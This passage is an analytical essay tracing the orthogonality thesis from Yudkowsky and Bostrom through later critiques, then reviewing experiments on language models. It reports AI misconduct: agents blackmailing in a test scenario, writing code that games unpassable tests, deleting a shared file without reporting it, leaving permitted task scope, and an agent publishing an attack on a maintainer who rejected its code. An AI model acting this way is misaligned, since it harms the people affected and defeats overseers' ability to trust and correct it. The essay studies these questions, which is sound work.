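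Petersen admits that it looks impossible for a machine to learn its final goal. Learning needs a standard of correctness, and if the machine tests its goal against a standard, then meeting that standard was its real final goal. He proposes *coherence* as the standard, meaning a good fit among all the machine's beliefs and possible goals. He considers coherence too formal to count as a goal itself. People seem to do something similar when they work out what they really want from life.

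Petersen then argues towards ethics, starting from the claim that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its own future selves. The philosopher Sharon Street gave Parfit's man a counterpart named Hortense, who books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified when the day comes, so she has to hire thugs to drag her there, and Petersen doubts that she is a single agent at all. A program that can copy and divide itself has no sharp line between its future self and a separate descendant that shares its goals, so it will treat all these successors as parts of one project. By the same reasoning, it will count its human designers as predecessors in that project. The designers wanted paperclips that people could use, and their intentions help to settle what the program's goal is. There is also no sharp line between the designers' goals and everyone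 else's, so the machine ends up looking for the most coherent combination of all creatures' goals. Petersen thinks this is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

The step back to the designers seems the weakest. Learning where a goal came from doesn't oblige anybody to adopt the purposes of its source. A woman may know that her grandparents raised her mother to produce a family of priests, and fully understand why, without wanting to become a priest. An AI would treat its makers' intentions as authoritative if they had built it to regard its goal as whatever they meant, which is close to the design Yudkowsky wanted in 2001. An agent can also be coherent and have cruel goals, as Gibbard's Caligula does.

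Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent, because his argument depends on several claims that are each plausible but less likely to all be true. He also excludes machines with goals simple enough to specify exactly, such as making paperclips of a precise alloy and shape. If a superintelligence can have such a goal, he writes, "we would still be in serious trouble".

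### Every mind and this one

Yudkowsky concluded that for every argument, there is some mind that it doesn't move. But a forecaster usually wants to know whether one particular AI will be moved by the arguments it is likely to meet. Even if no argument moves every mind, a short talk about suffering might move this one. Yudkowsky wrote that being compelling is a property of the minds that process arguments, so the way to find out is to examine how the AI processes them. Biko's machine compares numbers of heaps. A machine built to be uncertain about its own goals, and to treat a good objection as evidence about them, would respond to the same objection differently.

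The pill example also doesn't settle which goals an AI will have when its builders finish shaping it. If they get its goals roughly right by the time it can protect them, it will resist losing good values as firmly as it would have resisted losing bad ones.

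## How the corrections became the orthogonality thesis

By 2010, Yudkowsky's replies to the two expectations were scattered across a long technical text, a book chapter and dozens of blog posts. That year he and his colleagues summarized some of them in a few lines, and described the task as reaching into the "enormous design space of possible minds" to select an AI that prefers to be Friendly. Two years later Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, combined the replies into a single claim, the orthogonality thesis, which other philosophers could attack.

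### From the monster to the thesis

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) opens with the same topic as Yudkowsky's chapter, under the heading "Avoiding anthropomorphism". Bostrom describes a space of all possible minds in which human minds form a small, tight cluster. He gives the example of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, who seem vastly different to us, though someone looking at their brains side by side might be unable to tell which was whose. He then quotes Yudkowsky's passage about the bug-eyed monster, citing the 2008 chapter.

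In "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), Nick Bostrom argued that an AI's goals could be even less human than an alien's. Because an intelligent alien would have evolved, it would not be very surprising if it cared about food, injury or its young, and a social alien might even resent free-riders. An AI need not care about any of these things. Its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

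Bostrom stated the thesis on the next page: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." Orthogonal axes are at right angles, as on a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. Bostrom claimed that nearly every point on this graph describes an agent that could exist. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.

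The orthogonality thesis allows for some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. An agent may also need to connect a goal to its decision-making to count as having it, which takes some processing power. And a mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid will probably not stay intelligent for long.

It is fairly clear from these documents that the orthogonality thesis developed from the earlier corrections. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, also credits Bostrom with the first formal statement of the thesis and finds the idea implicit in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter.

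### If beliefs can motivate

Bostrom compared his thesis to a view of David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher, who held that a belief never moves anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, a machine could believe that cruelty is wrong and still have no motive to avoid it. Many philosophers reject Hume's view, so Bostrom gave three ways in which the thesis could be true without it:

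1. The belief that cruelty is wrong does motivate the machine, but a standing desire for something else is strong enough to override it.
2. Beliefs of this kind would motivate any mind that had them, but a mind can become arbitrarily intelligent without acquiring them.
3. Somebody builds a system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire, and it still steers the world very effectively towards some goal.

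The first way, in which the machine knows the moral truths but does not act on them, concedes the most to an opponent. It still seems plausible, since people often do what they believe is wrong. The second, in which the machine never finds those truths, is harder to defend. If moral truths exist and a good reasoner can find them, a superintelligence would have to find every other kind of truth and miss only these. Such a machine may be possible, but it would be peculiar, and some later versions of the thesis rule out peculiarities of this sort.

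### What became of each early claim

Bostrom kept some of what Yudkowsky had argued between 2001 and 2008 and dropped the rest.

| Early claim | What became of it in 2012 |
|---|---|
| Becoming intelligent does not make a mind good | The orthogonality thesis |
| Humans occupy a tiny part of the space of possible minds | The opening picture in support of the thesis |
| A mind judges a change to its goals by the goals it already has | "Goal-content integrity", on the list of convergent instrumental goals |
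| Some means are useful for almost any goal | The instrumental convergence thesis |
| A machine will not value itself for its own sake | Left behind, except as one possibility among many |
| A machine will not resent its makers | Left behind, except as one possibility among many |
| A machine will not bend its beliefs in its own favour | Left behind |

Nearly all of Yudkowsky's claims against expecting machines to be benevolent survived in the orthogonality thesis. Most of his claims against expecting them to rebel did not, because they were forecasts. In 2001 he wrote that a machine *would* lack resentment unless somebody put it there, whereas Bostrom wrote only that a machine *need not* have it.

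The thesis allows for a resentful machine. If almost any final goal can go with almost any level of intelligence, then revenge and self-interest can too. Citing orthogonality to show that AI won't hate us is therefore a misreading. The thesis counts only against forecasts that cover every intelligent machine, and it leaves open what a particular machine will want. Yudkowsky's forecasts also require his premise that nothing in the machine's history would have given it human motives. Bostrom's thesis doesn't depend on that premise, so it is much less likely to be wrong than the 2001 text, but it is also less informative.

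Bostrom didn't think the orthogonality thesis made it hopeless to forecast a machine's behavior. Forecasters can still ask questions that the thesis doesn't answer: what goal competent designers intended, whether the machine inherited its motives from a human mind, and which instrumental goals would serve it whatever its final goal was.

### Hibbard's reply

Friendly AI writers were not the only ones to separate goals from intelligence. Yudkowsky's draft chapter used Bill Hibbard's 2001 paper on superintelligent machines as an example of technical failure. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) answered that he had used reinforcement learning, which already separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them. In reinforcement learning, designers specify a reward and the system learns whatever behaviour earns the most of it, so they can change the reward without changing the learning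 method. Hibbard correctly added that Yudkowsky made the same separation in his own discussions of goals.

Yudkowsky had asked whether a superintelligence built to want smiling human faces would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley-faces. Hibbard thought the scenario was contradictory, because the machine would have to be clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley-face from a person.

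There is no contradiction, because Hibbard himself separated the machine's planning from its reward. The part that plans could tell a smile from a smiley-face and still pursue whatever the reward counts as a smile. His better point was that designers can train a network to recognise the difference. That is a claim about how well people can specify a goal, which is difficult because the designers would have to think of smiley-faces, and everything else that might pass for a smile, before the machine did.

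### Three claims under one name

People have used the name "orthogonality thesis" for at least three claims. The weakest is that an agent could exist with any combination of intelligence and goal. Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defended a version of this after observing that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". An agent cannot be highly efficient for long if its goal is to be much less efficient. It also cannot function if describing its goal takes five planets' worth of material, or if checking the goal takes twenty years each time. Armstrong therefore excluded goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated to use.

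Stuart Armstrong's best argument for the orthogonality thesis involves an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that only answers questions, and does so accurately. Suppose somebody connects an Oracle to an AI of ordinary human ability that has some goal G. The second AI asks the Oracle what would happen under each plan it is considering and picks the plan that best achieves G. Together they are a superintelligence with goal G. Anyone who thinks that no superintelligence could have this goal must hold either that nobody can build an Oracle or that its predictions would become inaccurate when someone used them for the wrong purpose. The first claim is arguable, since an Oracle that always answers accurately would itself be a superintelligence of a very particular kind, but the second is absurd.

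Armstrong distinguished agents that could exist from agents that humans could build. He did not claim to have proved the thesis for the second group. He claimed only that high intelligence places "extremely little constraint" on their goals.

The strong form of the thesis is that one goal is no harder to combine with intelligence than another. Yudkowsky distinguished it from the weak form in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry for the reference site Arbital. Suppose aliens offered us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we made. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make many of them. We would do research, plan ahead and remember to eat. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake has to answer the same questions, so according to the strong form its design need not be twisted or inefficient. The claim does not cover difficulty that comes from the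 goal itself, such as the impossibility of making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

The strong form of the thesis could turn out to be false. Perhaps an agent could stay devoted to paperclips only by never thinking clearly about why it wants them, while a person making paperclips for money could think as clearly as they liked. The agent would then have a handicap that the person lacks. Bostrom's second argument that doesn't rely on Hume supports only the weak form, because it involves a mind that misses a whole class of truths, which is a defect.

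Yudkowsky also reported a more worrying possibility from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Christiano gave some weight to the idea that only certain goals can remain stable in a powerful AI, perhaps because trainers can properly supervise only goals about the machine's own sense data. If so, the strong form of the orthogonality thesis would be false, and human-friendly goals might be among those that don't last.

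The third claim, a statistical one, is that among the AIs people actually build, you can infer little about an AI's goals from its intelligence. To show the differences in symbols, let I be a level of intelligence and G a final goal.

| Version | What it says |
|---|---|
| Possible in principle | For almost every pair of I and G, at least one such agent could exist |
| No harder for one goal than another | length of the agent's program ≈ length needed for I + length needed for G + a constant |
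| Likely in practice | P(G given I) ≈ P(G) among the AIs that people build |

The middle row follows a reading by Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at Yudkowsky's institute. The version in the first row can be true while the version in the third row is false. This would happen if people built 100 superintelligences, of which 99 were kind and one counted sand, while only half of the less intelligent AIs were kind.

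Almost all of Bostrom's and Armstrong's arguments support the first claim, that almost any pairing of intelligence and motivation is logically and physically possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that such arguments establish nothing more, and that "orthogonality" was a poor name for so weak a claim because it suggests a statistical one. The complaint is fair to many people who use the thesis in debate, but less fair to Armstrong, who told AI designers to treat it mainly as a warning. He expected real teams to train their AIs by particular methods that would aim at a narrow part of the range of possible goals.

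No version of the thesis includes the claim that developers can easily give an AI the goal they choose. Bostrom added a footnote to prevent this misunderstanding, writing that even if we knew how to build a superintelligence, giving it some arbitrary goal, or one that respects humans, might be hard in practice. A design with the chosen goal may be no more complicated than other designs, but developers would still have to find it.

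### Two kinds of intelligence

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept the thesis in a narrow sense and deny that anyone can use it to show that AI threatens human survival. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstructed the usual argument like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
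3. Therefore superintelligent AI is a risk to the existence of humanity.

Müller and Cannon argued that "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises. In the first it means general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. A chess program has plenty of instrumental intelligence but no information about anything beyond the board, and they asked how such a system could get out of control. In their view, a machine with general intelligence might get out of control, but it could also think about whether its goals were any good. A person brought up to care only about counting sand could reflect on this goal and give it up, and they asked why the machine couldn't do the same.

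Häggström answered that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He couldn't think of any part of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal, so a machine that is good enough at serving its goal will have all the abilities that Müller and Cannon call general, including the ability to think about ethics. But the machine would still judge any new final goal by its present one, as with the murder pill.

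Häggström described one case in which a paperclip maker would change its final goal. A more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures it. If the paperclip maker adopts its captor's goal, the captor will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. If it refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip the captor comes across. The paperclip maker works out that accepting leads to more paperclips, so it becomes a conservationist. A machine can therefore revise its final goal after reflection, but in this case the value of ecosystems played no part in the decision.

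The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligence couldn't see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. Häggström replied that a machine which switched goals for this reason would never have been a paperclip maximiser. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until something worthier turned up. This answer is consistent, but if every apparent change of goal shows that the machine had a different goal to begin with, no such change can count against the thesis. The interesting question is then whether real machines have fixed final goals in this strict sense. Häggström was unsure whether humans have such goals.

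Another philosopher, Leonard Dung, gave a simpler reply in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, pointing out that the thesis separates intelligence from final goals but not from moral *reasoning*. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers and not care about their conclusions. To the objection that humans do revise their final goals, Dung suggested that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This seems a weak reply because it treats friendship and justice as mere means to staying alive, when some people have died for both.

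Dung's other reply takes up Hibbard's 2006 point. Reinforcement learning can make a system excellent at earning almost any reward, including a pointless one. Some video-game systems have learned to earn rewards in ways the designers didn't intend, such as moving in circles indefinitely. In these systems, skill and goal come from separate sources. Dung left open whether the same is true of the broad abilities a superintelligence would need. A reward for counting sand might never teach a machine physics or persuasion, however long the training lasted. If so, only some rewards lead to high intelligence, and the strong form of the orthogonality thesis fails for machines built this way.

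Dung also discussed the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to evidence and to moral considerations may depend on each other. If so, a system that became highly intelligent would usually acquire moral sensitivity in the process. Dung noted that this is compatible with Bostrom's wording, which concerns only what is possible. But it does challenge the third version, and a forecaster should take it more seriously than the objection from two meanings. It would support the hopeful forecast only if moral sensitivity included caring about moral considerations as well as understanding them.

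### Obliqueness

An earlier paper, *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström, 2019), looked for weak points in both the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses. It examined self-referential goals, moral realism, the untidiness of human motivation, and the physicist Max Tegmark's worry that a goal might stop making sense once a machine understood the world better. Häggström found the criticisms "far from conclusive", but thought they showed that the framework was still tentative.

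Taylor developed a worry close to Tegmark's in *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024). She rejected both strong orthogonality and the opposite view, which she called diagonality, that final goals converge to a point as intelligence increases. She argued that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without bringing all agents to the same ones. She called this relation "oblique" because on the graph it is neither a right angle nor a single line.

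One of her arguments is that beliefs and values are hard to separate. For example, two people are deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The second puts the odds of rain twice as high as the first does, but cares half as much about what happens in the rain.

| | Chance of rain | Value in rain (umbrella / none) | Value if dry (umbrella / none) | Expected value (umbrella / none) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
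| First person | 1/2 | 8 / 0 | 4 / 10 | 6 / 5 |
| Second person | 2/3 | 4 / 0 | 4 / 10 | 4 / 3⅓ |

Every expected value in the second row is two-thirds of the one above it, so the two people will make the same choice from these options and from any others that follow this pattern. Someone who sees only their behaviour can't tell which of them fears rain and which merely expects it. Taylor inferred that if intelligence affects beliefs, values are unlikely to be independent of it. But the example limits only what an observer can infer from behaviour, and a programmer could still store beliefs and values in separate files. Taylor thought it a stronger argument that weak minds can't maintain consistent preferences and strong minds tend to acquire them. That argument concerns the form of an agent's preferences and not their content, so, as with Omohundro's theorem, a perfectly consistent agent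 can still want nearly anything.

Taylor's argument about concepts is harder to answer. A goal has to be about something, and an agent replaces its picture of what exists as it becomes more intelligent. A machine whose goal is to save as many souls as possible may conclude that souls don't exist. Evolution shaped what humans want long before anyone knew any physics, and Taylor doubts that such wants can be satisfactorily translated into the terms of a much better theory. Even "paperclip" may look like an arbitrary category to a superintelligence. If she is right, a goal can't simply stay fixed while intelligence rises, because the agent has to decide what the old goal means in the new picture.

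How much this matters depends on how large the changes are. Taylor guessed that the angle between intelligence and values is about 3 degrees, close to full convergence, but admitted that it is unclear what the figure would measure. A commenter who thought her arguments did not refute the weak form of the thesis guessed 60 degrees. Designers could do little to shape a superintelligence's final goals if the angle were 3 degrees and a great deal if it were 60, but nobody has proposed a way to measure it.

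Obliqueness doesn't bring back the expectation of benevolence. Taylor says explicitly that it does not make superintelligences good, and her argument gives no reason to expect the drift to be towards kindness.

### Narrow training, broad effects

Experiments on language models can test whether training changes a model's conduct separately from its abilities, though they can't show what a superintelligence would want. The best-known result came from Betley, Tan and colleagues in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with code that contains a security hole, without mentioning it. The examples contained nothing else objectionable. The original model gave almost no misaligned answers to a selected set of questions unrelated to code, but after the training it gave them to about 20 per cent of the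 questions, saying, for instance, that AIs should enslave humans.

In a control experiment, the researchers used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user said it was for a computer security class. This model also learned to write insecure code, but its other answers stayed normal.

These results fit the possibility version of the thesis. Six thousand examples add little to what a large model knows, so the researchers had models with much the same knowledge but very different conduct. The results fit less well with the idea of a developer choosing a point on Bostrom's graph. The control experiment produced a model that writes insecure code but is otherwise decent, while the first kind of training aimed at the same narrow habit and changed much else too. Training can change several traits together, and which ones change may depend on something as slight as the reason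 a user gives for wanting the code.

Later work found similar spillovers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that contaminating 1 to 5 per cent of the training data was enough to make models dishonest in other domains. According to InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), Anthropic found in August 2026 that models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misconduct.

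### Do more capable models cheat less?

The statistical version needs a different kind of evidence, a comparison of behavior across many models. The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it provides part of that comparison. Gray Swan gave 20 models ordinary tasks to carry out as agents and recorded how often they cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Cheating also includes tampering with the scoring and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose.

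| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The statistical version of the orthogonality thesis predicts that capability and cheating are roughly unrelated. A wide range of cheating rates among capable agents isn't enough to show this. The three Google models could even suggest that capability and cheating are related, since the two from the newer generation cheat much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the cause could be greater capability, better training against cheating, or both. To separate these causes, researchers would have to train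 models of different sizes by the same method, then models of one size by different methods.

Bostrom's thesis is about final goals, meaning what an agent wants for its own sake. A cheating rate is also at best an indirect sign of those goals, because an agent that deletes another team's file may be indifferent to that team or may have misjudged what the instruction allowed.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations, where a model counts as cheating if it leaves the permitted scope of the task or breaks an explicit rule. According to a Chinese news report (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*), GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1 per cent), GPT-5.5 in 11.4 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 9.1 per cent and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent. These are lower bounds, because the automated monitor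 that searched the records may have missed some cases.

The rate did not fall steadily across the three OpenAI models. AISI's researchers thought that cheating depends largely on how a model is trained, including its alignment training, and not just on how capable it is. This is consistent with the statistical version, but five models from two companies are too few to establish it.

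## Human-like motives in machines trained on human writing

Yudkowsky remarked that complex adaptations no more appear in source code than pizzas grow on palm trees. This can be true without ruling out anger in a language model, because the model's source code is short and general, and its behavior depends mostly on billions of numbers that training adjusts. The remark leaves open whether learning to predict human writing can produce something that works like anger, as natural selection produced anger itself.

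### What the early texts allowed for

In a 2001 footnote, Yudkowsky described a fairly stupid AI that, when attacked, retrieves "punch back" from human literature. He wrote that an AI with so little sense of context might instead try to strangle its attacker, or burst into tears and accuse the attacker of not loving it any more. He thought an AI starting from a blank slate would probably need more than human intelligence to punch back for the right reasons.

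He did little more with the idea because he was interested in machines that derive their actions from goals. Still, the footnote describes well how a badly trained language model can fail, by producing a human response that would suit some story but not necessarily the model's own situation.

People also often suggested to Yudkowsky that an AI would turn out kind if it had kind parents. He responded in *Detached Lever Fallacy*, a blog post of 31 July 2008. The title comes from a television episode someone had described to him, in which the heroes capture an alien ship that can pass through asteroids, pry a lever off its bridge and install it on their own ship, which can then pass through asteroids too. In reality, they would have taken the control and left the machinery behind. He thought programmers made the same mistake when they typed "apple is a fruit" into a database and expected the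 program to know about apples. The word triggers everything a human reader's brain does with the sight, taste and handling of apples, and the database has none of that machinery.

He regarded a loving upbringing as another lever, one that works only if the child has the right inborn machinery. An animal that grows thick fur only in cold weather needs all the genes of one that is always furry, plus a way to sense cold and grow fur in response. Similarly, a child who becomes kind when people are kind to it needs more inborn machinery than a child who is kind regardless. A fish can't be raised to follow a religion because it lacks the machinery to respond to that upbringing. Children who grow up hearing a jumble of half-languages turn it into a creole, a true language with a grammar that the jumble lacked, so they do more than copy what they hear.

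Yudkowsky applied this reasoning to resentment as well. For an AI to notice its low status, develop a lasting hatred of its programmers and plot rebellion, somebody would have to write that response into it "line by line", and he couldn't see why anyone would. He thought unconditional niceness would be easier to program. An AI that only wanted paperclips would still want them after a childhood with loving parents.

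The fish is still a good example, because a machine with nothing in it that responds to love will not respond to love. The mistake was to assume that programmers would have to write the response. Human writing is full of people who sulk after an insult or grow loyal to someone who trusted them. A system that learns to continue such stories has to learn which treatment leads to which reaction, and it can learn this without anyone writing a rule. This does not settle whether the system itself reacts the same way.

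Bostrom came closer to this possibility in 2012, when he listed inheritance from a human template as one basis for predicting a machine's motives. He was thinking of a detailed copy of one person's brain running on a computer, and he warned that the copying or later enhancement could corrupt the person's values. A language model instead inherits from the writing of millions of people. Bostrom also thought it would be easier to build an AI that counts sand or calculates decimal places of pi than one with human-like values and dispositions. This is plausible if an engineer has to write the goal down. But when companies trained models on text, human-like dispositions were among the first results, even though the companies hadn't sought them. Bostrom could still say that displaying human dispositions is different from having human values, and much of the present dispute is about that difference.

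### From prediction to a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had only learned to predict text. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, but David secretly wants the job himself, so he gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, a model has to keep track of what David wants, what Linda doesn't know, and what an ambitious person might do about it. A model learns these things because it needs them to predict text, just as it needs multiplication to continue a worked sum correctly, and it can learn them without having evolved ambition.

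Developers turn such a model into an assistant by having it continue a transcript between a user and a helpful AI. An early method was to place fourteen sample conversations before the new one. Developers now also train the model further, rewarding good replies and discouraging bad ones. According to Marks and colleagues, who credit the idea to several earlier writers, users mainly interact with a character called the Assistant. The model writes the Assistant's lines much as it wrote David's. Marks and colleagues think it is risky to attribute goals and beliefs to the model itself but sensible to attribute them to the character, as readers do with characters in novels.

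On this account, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. If training rewards reply y to request x, then roughly

P(character given x and y) ∝ P(character) × P(y given x and character).

Some invented figures show how strong the effect could be. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the Assistant is a saboteur and a 99 per cent chance that it is a careful programmer. A saboteur hides a security hole in 80 per cent of programs, and a careful programmer leaves one in 1 per cent. After one rewarded example with a hole, the chance that the Assistant is a saboteur is

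(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 45 per cent,

and after a second it is about 98 per cent. But if the user had asked for insecure code, the careful programmer would supply it as readily as the saboteur, and the chance would stay at 1 per cent.

Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment in this way, including why it disappears when the user asks for the insecure code. They compare training on unrequested insecure code to praising a child for bullying, and training on requested insecure code to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. They doubt that training consists only of updates of this kind, but the idea makes sense of some results that would otherwise seem arbitrary. Models trained to use old-fashioned bird names also gave the number of US states as 38, as a nineteenth-century writer might. Another model was trained on many statements that an assistant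 called Pangolin replies in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, it replied in German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

### Blazers, paperclips and panic

Some evidence for this account comes from models that have talked about themselves as if they were human. Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when asked why humans crave sugar. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Developers had no obvious reason to reward these statements, but they are easy to explain if the model sometimes writes the Assistant as a human being.

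The model can also draw on fictional machines. Researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning for it, ending with the thought that it should be careful not to reveal its secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training had given Claude this goal, which is a common example in writing about AI takeover. Writers had used paperclips to illustrate how unlike ours a machine's goals might be, and their writing helped shape the model's answer.

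Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes wrote as if it were panicking while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning and decisions seemed to get worse when it did. If training had produced this behavior because it was useful, the model should have played better at those times.

Other researchers have looked for something like self-interest. In *AI–AI Bias* (2025), Walter Laurito and colleagues had language models choose between consumer products, academic papers and films from descriptions written by either people or language models. The models consistently tended to choose the options that a language model had described. They may just favour a style close to their own, though someone who expects machines to be loyal to their own kind will see loyalty here. Unlike an observer-centred goal, a preference for a style doesn't give the agent itself a special place. It could still put people who write their own job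 applications or research proposals at a disadvantage if models come to screen them.

### Emotion concepts inside Claude

A model that writes about panic might have nothing behind the word, like the database with the apple. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, tested this by looking inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 words for emotions and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each one, in which a character experiences that emotion. As the model processes a text, its internal state at each point is a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers over the stories about one emotion and subtracted the average across emotions:

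emotion vector = average state for this emotion − average state across all emotions.

They also removed patterns that were prominent in emotionally neutral text. They could then measure how active a vector was while the model read or wrote other text, and add the vector to the model's state to see what changed.

The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user mentions taking a dose of Tylenol, given in milligrams, for back pain. When the researchers changed only the number, from a safe dose to a dangerous one, the activity of the emotion vectors also changed. So the model's concepts of emotion are connected to what is happening in a situation, which is part of what the detached lever lacked.

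The vectors also affect what the model chooses. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between every pair of 64 activities, in both orders, for a total of 4,032 comparisons. They ranked the activities using Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, the model would then choose an activity that had been level with another about 77 per cent of the time with the "blissful" vector and 15 per cent with the "hostile" one.

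The researchers then used the vectors in a version of the blackmail scenario. They tested an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the finished one so readily recognised that it was being tested that it never blackmailed anyone. The table gives the results for changes equal to 5 per cent of the typical size of the model's internal state.

| Change to the model's state | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
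| None | 22% |
| More "desperate" | 72% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% |

Other emotions had effects that a novelist might have predicted. A little extra anger made blackmail more common, but a lot made it less common, because the agent told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage over Kyle. With less nervousness, the agent blackmailed more often and expressed few moral reservations. Extra happiness and extra sadness both made blackmail rarer, so negative emotions don't simply lead to bad conduct. Yudkowsky had compared the internal organisation of anger to that of an organ. Something in this model links anger to retaliation and poor planning, and it most likely came from human writing.

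The effects extended to cheating, which the researchers tested with seven programming tasks whose tests no legitimate solution could pass. The model cheated in about 5 per cent of runs when they strongly suppressed the "desperate" vector, and in about 70 per cent when they strongly increased it. One task was to add up lists of numbers faster than the computer could. The numbers in the test lists happened to be evenly spaced, so a formula would give the right totals. In one run with the vector increased, the model wrote a program that checked up to ten numbers and, if they were evenly spaced, assumed that the rest were too. The model's written reasoning in that run showed no clear sign of desperation.

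Artificially strengthening a vector shows that it can cause blackmail, but not how much it contributes when nobody intervenes. The researchers therefore ran six versions of the scenario fifty times each without altering the vector. The "desperate" vector tended to be more active in versions that led to more blackmail, though the match was imperfect and there were only six versions. Sofroniew and colleagues expect many other processes to be involved, some of them not human-like.

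One result fits surprisingly well with Yudkowsky's 2001 argument that a machine's picture of the world need not put the machine at its centre. The researchers found separate vectors for the current speaker's emotions and the other party's, but none reserved for the Assistant. The model uses the same vectors for the Assistant, the user and fictional characters. It could still harm Kyle, because it writes the Assistant's part, and any desperation it attributes to the Assistant affects what the Assistant does.

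### Function and feeling

Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble an emotional person's and are partly caused by the model's internal emotion concepts. They state that this doesn't imply that the model feels anything. A frightened person has a racing heart and stress hormones, and usually stays frightened for a while. But the vectors for these concepts track whichever emotion matters most for the next few words, and the researchers found no lasting emotional state in the model's activity, although their methods could have missed one.

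People are quick to assume that a program has feelings, even when there is very little behind its words. Bostrom had warned about this with the example of ELIZA, a simple conversation program of the 1960s that some people believed had real understanding. The Claude experiments are much better evidence of internal structure than a fluent reply is, but they measure only what that structure does, which leaves open whether the model has any subjective experience.

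For a forecaster, how a machine's internal states affect its behavior is a more urgent question than whether the machine feels them. Yudkowsky's claims about retaliation and rebellion were about what machines would be motivated to do, so a state that reliably leads to blackmail counts equally against those claims whether or not the machine feels it.

### The maintainer who rejected some code

In February 2026 an AI agent did something close to retaliating against a person who had rejected its code. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a Python graph-drawing library downloaded about 130 million times a month. The volunteers were struggling to review a flood of poor code from AI tools, so they required every new contribution to involve a human who could show that they understood it. When an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change, Shambaugh closed the request as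 routine. The agent then published an angry article about him. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), he describes the article as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code.

The agent had no adrenaline or tribal ancestors, but its model had presumably been trained on many complaints by programmers about people who rejected their work. The article may also have been a means to an end, since public shaming sometimes works. If so, it was a poor one, because a volunteer who enforces a rule against unsupervised agents is unlikely to relax it after one of them attacks him. Yudkowsky's footnote describes this sort of insensitivity to context.

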